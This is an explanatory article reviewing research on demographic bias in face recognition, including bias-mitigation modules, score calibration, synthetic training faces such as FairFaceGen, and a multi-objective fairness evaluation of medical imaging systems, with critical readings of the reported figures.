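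The VGGFace2 result also deserves somewhat less weight because the RFW benchmark had already influenced the method it was used to test. Kotwal and Marcel's first attempt did not correct for the unequal sizes of the groups, and both accuracy and fairness on RFW got worse. They then gave the groups balanced weights and tested on RFW again.

Linghu and colleagues, including Marcel, also point out that they tested the network on people who were in its training data. It was trained on MS1MV3, a cleaned version of the MS-Celeb collection, and RFW is a subset of MS-Celeb. This overlap affects the results both before and after tuning, so it doesn't account for the gain, but the gain might be different for people outside the training data.

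Accuracy is also a poor guide to equalized odds, because it mixes the two kinds of error. In the earlier example, the system gets nine of ten pairs right in each group, so the spread in accuracy is zero even though the groups have opposite kinds of error. The RFW figures also come from a loose threshold, at which the tuned network accepted 2.24% of impostor pairs.

### Changing the image instead of the network

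Later in 2024, in *Demographic Fairness Transformer for Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition*, Kotwal and Marcel described a small module that modifies a face image before passing it to a frozen recognition network. Poor image capture can cause bias, and they reasoned that the correction should be made while the pixels are still available.

The module processes the image along several parallel paths, eight in the main experiments. It then calculates a weight for each path from the image, blends the results using those weights, and turns the blend back into an image. During training, the module must also predict the person's ethnicity from the weights, which makes the blend depend on demographic features. Training also penalizes differences between groups in the average similarity of genuine pairs. In use, the module needs no label and does not have to place anyone in a single category.

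With a ResNet-50 network trained on an ethnically balanced dataset, average accuracy on RFW rose from 94.64% to 96.13%, and the spread fell from 1.11 to 0.59. The paper's text reports a new spread of 0.47 and a reduction of more than half, but the group accuracies in its table yield 0.59, a reduction of 47%. In the same comparison, regularized training reached an average accuracy of 95.80% and a spread of 0.65.

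The module was sensitive to its settings. Kotwal and Marcel tried eight combinations of the number of paths and the penalty weight on the smaller ResNet-34, and the spread ranged from 0.70 to 1.17. Their main result for that network is the best of the eight, which they selected using the same benchmark they used to evaluate it. Gains were smaller for stronger networks. A 100-layer network improved only from 96.84% to 97.22%, and its spread fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

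In 2026, Linghu and colleagues retested the Fairness Transformer and score normalization on RFW, using one threshold for everyone. They did not retest regularized training. Lower Gini coefficients mean more equal error rates.

| | TMR | Gini, false matches | Gini, false non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, unmodified | 74.09% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| With score normalization | 75.26% | 0.58 | 0.11 |
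| With Fairness Transformer | 72.23% | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 100 layers, unmodified | 75.35% | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| With score normalization | 76.13% | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| With Fairness Transformer | 76.55% | 0.94 | 0.15 |

Score normalization narrowed both gaps, while the Fairness Transformer narrowed the gap in false non-matches and widened the one in false matches. This may be because the module's fairness penalty applies only to genuine pairs. But the false match coefficients in the test rise in steps of about 0.06, which is what about eleven false matches in total would produce. If so, the Fairness Transformer's increases come from one or two false matches landing in a different group. Linghu was also the lead author of the normalization method that did well.

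Researchers like small add-ons because retraining a large network is expensive. *Mitigating Bias in Facial Recognition Systems* (Conti and Clémençon, 2024) also leaves the network frozen, but its module works on the network's output and treats the network as a black box.

### Calibration without group labels

Both of Kotwal and Marcel's methods still need demographic labels for training, but the method in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) uses none at any stage. Brown and Russell start from the observation that the same similarity score can imply different probabilities of a match for different kinds of face. Groups that are rare in the training data tend to occupy sparse regions of the feature space, where the network's scores are less reliable.

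Their simplest version takes the midpoint m of the two feature vectors, which indicates roughly what kind of face is involved, and combines it with the similarity score s:

P(genuine) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·m + c·s + b))

The weights w, c and b come from pairs whose identities are known. If c is positive, requiring a fixed probability sets a threshold on s that changes gradually with the midpoint. Thresholds therefore still differ between people, and the differences can partly follow ethnicity because feature vectors contain demographic information. The method avoids classifying anyone, but it leaves open whether unequal thresholds are acceptable.

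Brown and Russell want to avoid "leveling down", in which a system becomes more equal by serving some groups worse, as happened with MORPH. To check for this, they measure how reliably genuine pairs outscore impostor pairs within each group. The simple version improved this measure for every group in five of nine combinations of dataset and network. Linghu and colleagues' normalization did so in none. A method that gives each group one mean and one standard deviation cannot improve this measure, because it leaves the order of scores within the group unchanged.

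Brown and Russell's results are weaker at a strict threshold, with an overall FMR of 0.1%. At that threshold, the simple version raised the TMR of every group in only one of the nine combinations. On the largest dataset, the TMR of the worst-served group fell slightly for two of the three networks, from 79.9% to 79.6% in one case.

At the same strict threshold, Brown and Russell found that score normalization, applied to an ArcFace network on RFW, narrowed the largest gap in FMR from 0.47 to 0.40 percentage points but widened the gap in TMR from 9.9 to 26.0 points. Two other networks showed the same pattern. This contradicts the Zurich retest, in which false non-matches became more equal, though the two teams used different networks. It fits the 2024 finding that aligning impostor scores can push genuine scores apart. An operator would have to measure both error rates on its own system before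 relying on normalization.

Adaptive Calibration also depends on suitable data. When Brown and Russell discarded 95% of the African pairs used to fit it, the simple version still ranked African pairs better than an ordinary Platt curve did, but its probabilities became less accurate than the curve's. The method needs enough faces from every group, which is hard for an operator to check without labels, even though the method itself doesn't use them.

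## Synthetic training faces and fairness research beyond face recognition

Researchers struggle to collect enough faces from every group. Otroshi Shahreza, Ecabert and colleagues (2024) point out in *SDFR* that the large face collections were built from internet images gathered without the consent of the people shown. MS-Celeb, VGGFace2 and MegaFace are no longer officially available, according to Rahimi, Ecabert and Marcel (2023) in *Toward responsible face datasets*. Idiap wrote in *reSponsible fAir FacE Recognition*, its description of SAFER, that no large collection is evenly distributed by gender, race and age. Some collections are balanced by ethnicity alone, such as BUPT-Balancedface, which has about 7,000 people from each of four groups.

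Idiap's early work on synthetic faces used them to test recognition systems rather than train them. Colbois, de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2021), in *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets*, used generated faces to recreate three tests from a collection of real photographs, then ran six recognition systems on the recreated tests to see whether the results would lead to the same conclusions. That question is still open. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) notes that even researchers who propose new synthetic training sets evaluate them on real photographs.

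### Steering a generator towards chosen groups

A face generator such as StyleGAN3 turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Random codes give random faces, and nobody knows in advance which codes will produce, say, a Hispanic woman. Rahimi and colleagues found such codes in four steps:

1. They took MORPH, whose photographs carry labels for age, sex and race. For each photograph, an existing network estimated the latent code from which StyleGAN3 would reproduce it.
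2. They trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses data and then restores it, to reduce each code to 512 numbers. In the original codes, no single number controls a single demographic trait. The training therefore also pulled together the compressed codes of people from the same group and pushed apart those of people from different groups, separately for each trait.
3. For each group, they fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the compressed codes. It describes where the group's codes lie as the sum of 1,000 bell-shaped clouds.
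4. To make a new face, they drew a random point from the group's mixture, restored it to a full latent code and gave that to StyleGAN3.

The quantity they minimized in the second step was:

total loss = λ₁ × grouping loss + λ₂ × reconstruction loss

They set λ₁ to 100 and λ₂ to 1. Without the reconstruction loss, the autoencoder could separate the groups neatly but lose the information needed to generate a face.

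Rahimi and colleagues then generated 1,000 faces for each sex and for each of three ethnic groups, and reported that a separate classifier recognised the intended groups. They left out Asian faces because MORPH contains too few of them. The method can generate any number of faces from a group, but it first needs enough labelled photographs of that group.

The method also produces only one image per person, whereas a recognition network usually learns from several. Rahimi and colleagues showed that they could control who appears in a dataset, but they did not train a network on the generated faces, so they did not show that the method reduces bias.

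### How a generator inherits bias

A generator learns the distribution of its training photographs, so without steering it produces roughly the same mix of people. Huber, Luu and colleagues measured this with automatic classifiers in *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (2023). White people made up 80.5% of CASIA-WebFace, a set of real photographs, and 80.2% of a synthetic set from a generator trained on it. Some imbalances grew. The share of men rose from 55% to over 60%. In FFHQ, another set of real photographs, about 4% of the faces were in the oldest age class (60 and over), but the share was 0.6% and 0.2% in two synthetic sets derived from it.

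Bias can also enter through the recognition network that many methods use to check that several generated images still show the same person. If that network confuses members of some group with one another, the check is unreliable for that group.

Huber and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether networks trained on synthetic faces are more biased than those trained on real ones, though they are often cited for finding that they are. They report higher bias in their introduction but describe it as similar in their conclusion. On RFW, a benchmark with four ethnic groups, the spread in accuracy was 3.15 for a network trained on real faces and between 3.76 and 4.45 for three trained on synthetic faces, which indicates more bias. But the ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates indicates less bias, at 2.10 for the network trained on real faces and between 1.34 and 2.01 for the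 other three. Their ratios were lower partly because they were so inaccurate. The one with a ratio of 1.34 was wrong on 40% of African pairs and 30% of Caucasian pairs. On a second benchmark, two of the three networks trained on synthetic faces had a smaller spread in accuracy than the one trained on real faces.

The FRCSyn competition, held at two conferences in 2024, had one task for networks trained only on synthetic faces and another for networks trained on a mixture of synthetic and real ones. The first round limited participants to two existing synthetic datasets. The competition's trade-off score is the average accuracy minus the spread between groups. Idiap lists a follow-up study, *FRCSyn-onGoing*, among its publications, and its researchers later cited it as evidence that training only on synthetic faces lagged behind training on a similar amount of real data.

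Idiap organised its own competition, SDFR, the same year and let participants create new datasets, but not with generators trained on real photographs with identity labels. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues report that every final entry was most accurate on Caucasian faces and least accurate on African ones. The best entry scored 86.3% on Caucasian faces and 77.3% on African faces.

A network trained on about 490,000 real photographs from CASIA-WebFace had almost the same spread as that entry (3.66 against 3.70), though it was more accurate. A network trained on four million real photographs was between 97.1% and 99.0% accurate for every group. The size and variety of the training data therefore seem to affect the gap between groups at least as much as whether the faces are real.

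### Idiap's test of balanced synthetic faces

Idiap's most thorough study of the question is *Investigation of accuracy and bias in face recognition trained with synthetic data* (Korshunov, Kotwal and colleagues, 2025). The study used two text-to-image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1-dev, to build a dataset called FairFaceGen. The prompts covered every combination of seven age groups, four races (white, Black, East Asian and Hispanic) and two genders. Each generator produced 200 faces for each of the 56 combinations, giving 11,200 synthetic people per generator. The prompts varied hair, glasses, lighting and background at random so that these would not differ systematically between groups.

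Other generators then made 8 to 32 images of each person in different poses and conditions. One, Arc2Face, works from a recognition network's description of the face. The others were four versions of IP-Adapter, a tool that makes an image generator follow a reference picture.

Korshunov and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 network on each version of FairFaceGen, on three other synthetic datasets and on two real ones, all with about 10,000 people. The other synthetic datasets included HyperFace and Digi2Real, both from Idiap. The table shows percentage accuracy on RFW, with one threshold for all groups, and the TMR on IJB-C at an FMR of 0.01%.

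| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Spread | TMR, IJB-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace42M subset (real) | 81.80 | 84.20 | 90.12 | 85.12 | 3.03 | 89.5 |
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 87.40 | 85.07 | 92.13 | 87.60 | 2.56 | 15.9 |
| DCFace | 73.33 | 79.38 | 86.22 | 82.00 | 4.67 | 81.0 |
| HyperFace | 74.88 | 81.50 | 86.27 | 83.32 | 4.18 | 75.7 |
| Digi2Real | 77.52 | 76.82 | 82.97 | 78.63 | 2.39 | 73.0 |
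| Stable Diffusion, IP-Adapters | 74.60 | 74.58 | 77.18 | 75.43 | 1.06 | 58.6 |
| Stable Diffusion, Arc2Face, 16 images | 76.45 | 76.55 | 79.43 | 76.73 | 1.24 | 68.9 |
| Stable Diffusion, Arc2Face, 24 images | 78.17 | 78.45 | 81.42 | 77.73 | 1.45 | 27.0 |
| Flux, Arc2Face, 16 images | 74.78 | 76.32 | 77.90 | 73.90 | 1.52 | 69.2 |

The gaps narrowed, with the smallest spread, 1.06, about a third of the spread with the WebFace42M subset. With roughly 6,000 pairs per group, each accuracy can vary by about half a point by chance, so the differences among the three Stable Diffusion versions mean little, but the difference from the real datasets is too large to dismiss.

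However, accuracy was lower for every group than with either real dataset. Compared with the WebFace42M subset, the version with the smallest spread lowered accuracy by 12.9 points for Caucasian faces and 7.2 points for African faces. This is leveling down, since the African group gains nothing. The real datasets also have higher FRCSyn trade-off scores, at 82.3 and 85.5, than the best version of FairFaceGen, at 77.5.

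The results are more encouraging when compared with other synthetic datasets. The Stable Diffusion version with 24 images per person reached 78.17% on African faces, the highest of any synthetic set and almost five points above DCFace. When developers cannot use real photographs, this improvement benefits the group for which synthetic data usually works worst.

Korshunov and colleagues credit demographic balancing for the smaller gaps, but their experiment doesn't isolate its effect. They did not train on an unbalanced version of FairFaceGen, and the other synthetic datasets differ in their generators as well as their demographics. Flux images led to larger gaps than Stable Diffusion images made from the same prompts. The prompts included no Indian faces, yet the Indian group did about as well as the African and Asian groups with the Stable Diffusion versions. Korshunov and colleagues suggest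 that the look of the images matters too, since Flux tends to produce polished portraits while Stable Diffusion's pictures resemble everyday photographs.

The results at the strict threshold are erratic. Increasing the number of images per person from 16 to 24 cut the TMR on IJB-C from 68.9% to 27.0%, and 32 images cut it to 9.0%, although accuracy on easier tests mostly improved. When the researchers reduced DCFace from 54 to 20 images per person, its TMR fell from 81.0% to 0.1%, and they could not explain why. Even the real CASIA-WebFace dataset reached only 15.9%. The FairFaceGen version with the best trade-off score would therefore be a poor choice for a border gate.

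FairFaceGen also falls short of Idiap's standard for ethical data. The SDFR organisers had excluded datasets made with Stable Diffusion because the model was trained on captioned web images and can generate pictures of famous people from their names. They had also argued that a dataset still depends on scraped photographs if its makers use a recognition network trained on them. Arc2Face uses both an older version of Stable Diffusion and a network trained on WebFace42M. On its *FairFaceGen* page, Idiap offers the dataset for research on accuracy and bias, where these dependencies matter less than they would in a commercial product.

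### Balancing with other generators

In *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness*, Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues (2024) found that balancing helped less. They started with three synthetic datasets, one of which contained 8,290 Caucasian and 252 African identities. They used a classifier to guide the original generators and added identities until each dataset had 1,250 from each of four groups.

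Balancing DCFace did not equalize accuracy across demographic groups. A network trained on the balanced version scored 82.2% on Caucasian faces and 70.0% on African ones. The spread in its accuracy was 4.45, compared with 3.62 for a network trained on the same number of real people from the unbalanced CASIA-WebFace. One plausible reason is that a generator trained on few African faces can produce more of them without adding much variety.

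Atzori and colleagues also mixed 5,000 synthetic people with 5,000 real ones from BUPT-Balancedface. The three mixtures had spreads of 2.33, 2.41 and 3.06, against 2.72 for 10,000 real people from the same dataset. When they randomly distorted the training images to add variety, the mixtures' spreads were between 3.04 and 3.34, against 3.21 for the real people alone. They conclude that adding balanced synthetic data had minimal impact on fairness.

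But the best mixture raised accuracy for every group, which the spread does not show. Accuracy on African faces rose from 72.7% to 79.5%, and the other groups gained between 4.7 and 6.5 points. The unbalanced CASIA-WebFace still did better, with 87.5% on African faces.

These results may differ from Idiap's because FairFaceGen's text-to-image generators learned from more varied pictures than Atzori and colleagues' generators, which relied mainly on FFHQ and CASIA-WebFace. Another option is to start from a network that already works well. In *Synthetic Data for the Mitigation of Demographic Biases in Face Recognition*, Melzi, Rathgeb and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned existing systems on balanced synthetic faces. Korshunov and colleagues cite this work as having reduced racial bias on RFW. They recommend combining synthetic and real images but did not test this.

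Synthetic data has become more competitive. According to *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), networks trained on two recent synthetic datasets, VariFace and VIGFace, outperform one trained on CASIA-WebFace. This is an advance, but the CASIA-WebFace network's result on IJB-C suggests that it is a weak baseline. Korshunov and colleagues also object that VariFace's developers did not report results on difficult tests such as IJB-C.

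### Comparing medical systems that trade accuracy for fairness

Idiap has published little fairness research with a clear method and result outside face recognition. According to its description, SAFER was expected to help with speaker, iris and fingerprint recognition, but all four entries in Idiap's *Publications for keyword "Demographic bias"* concern faces. However, the list omits *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework*, a substantial study of medical images by Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025).

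Developers can often adjust a diagnostic system to favour accuracy or equal treatment, so a single test result describes only one of its possible settings. Özbulak and colleagues evaluate the whole range by plotting each setting as a point, with accuracy on one axis and a fairness measure on each of the others. They discard any point that is worse than another on at least one measure and no better on the rest, as Howard and colleagues did with face recognition algorithms. The remaining points form the Pareto front.

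Their main measure of a front is its hypervolume. Suppose a system has one setting with an accuracy of 0.8 and a gap of 0.1 between groups, and another with an accuracy of 0.6 and no gap. Subtracting each gap from 1 makes higher values better on both axes and gives the points (0.8, 0.9) and (0.6, 1.0). The hypervolume is the area covered by the two rectangles that stretch from the worst possible point, (0, 0), to these points:

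hypervolume = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.78

With more fairness measures, the area becomes a volume. Four other indicators describe how many settings are on the front, what share of all settings they make up, how evenly they are distributed and how wide a range they cover. Özbulak and colleagues plot all five indicators on a radar chart and use the enclosed area, scaled from 0 to 1, as an overall score.

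They compared two systems on each of three sets of medical images:

| Images | Groups compared | Hypervolume | Radar area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs (diabetic eye disease) | Obese and non-obese patients | 0.64 and **0.70** | 0.40 and **0.44** |
| Chest X-rays (tuberculosis) | Men and women | **0.86** and 0.79 | **0.29** and 0.26 |
| Retinal nerve scans (glaucoma) | Sexes and three racial groups | **0.76** and 0.73 | 0.28 and **0.35** |

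For glaucoma, the two scores rank the systems differently. Özbulak and colleagues prefer the second system because it has a larger radar area, although they describe hypervolume elsewhere as the more reliable measure. The radar area gives all five indicators equal weight, which they acknowledge as a limitation, so a system can score well by offering many settings even if they aren't especially good. In one of their simulations, an adjustable system had a radar area of 0.43, compared with 0.12 for a fixed system, but less than half the fixed system's hypervolume.

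A more serious problem is that a model useless for diagnosis could widen the range of the front and so raise the system's radar score. In the first glaucoma system, the most accurate of the three reported models had an accuracy of 0.78 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.09 between men and women. Another had no gap, but its accuracy was 0.54 and its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.70. A model that declared every patient ill would get the same figures, because slightly more than half of the patients have glaucoma. A hospital would need to set a minimum accuracy before comparing systems this way.
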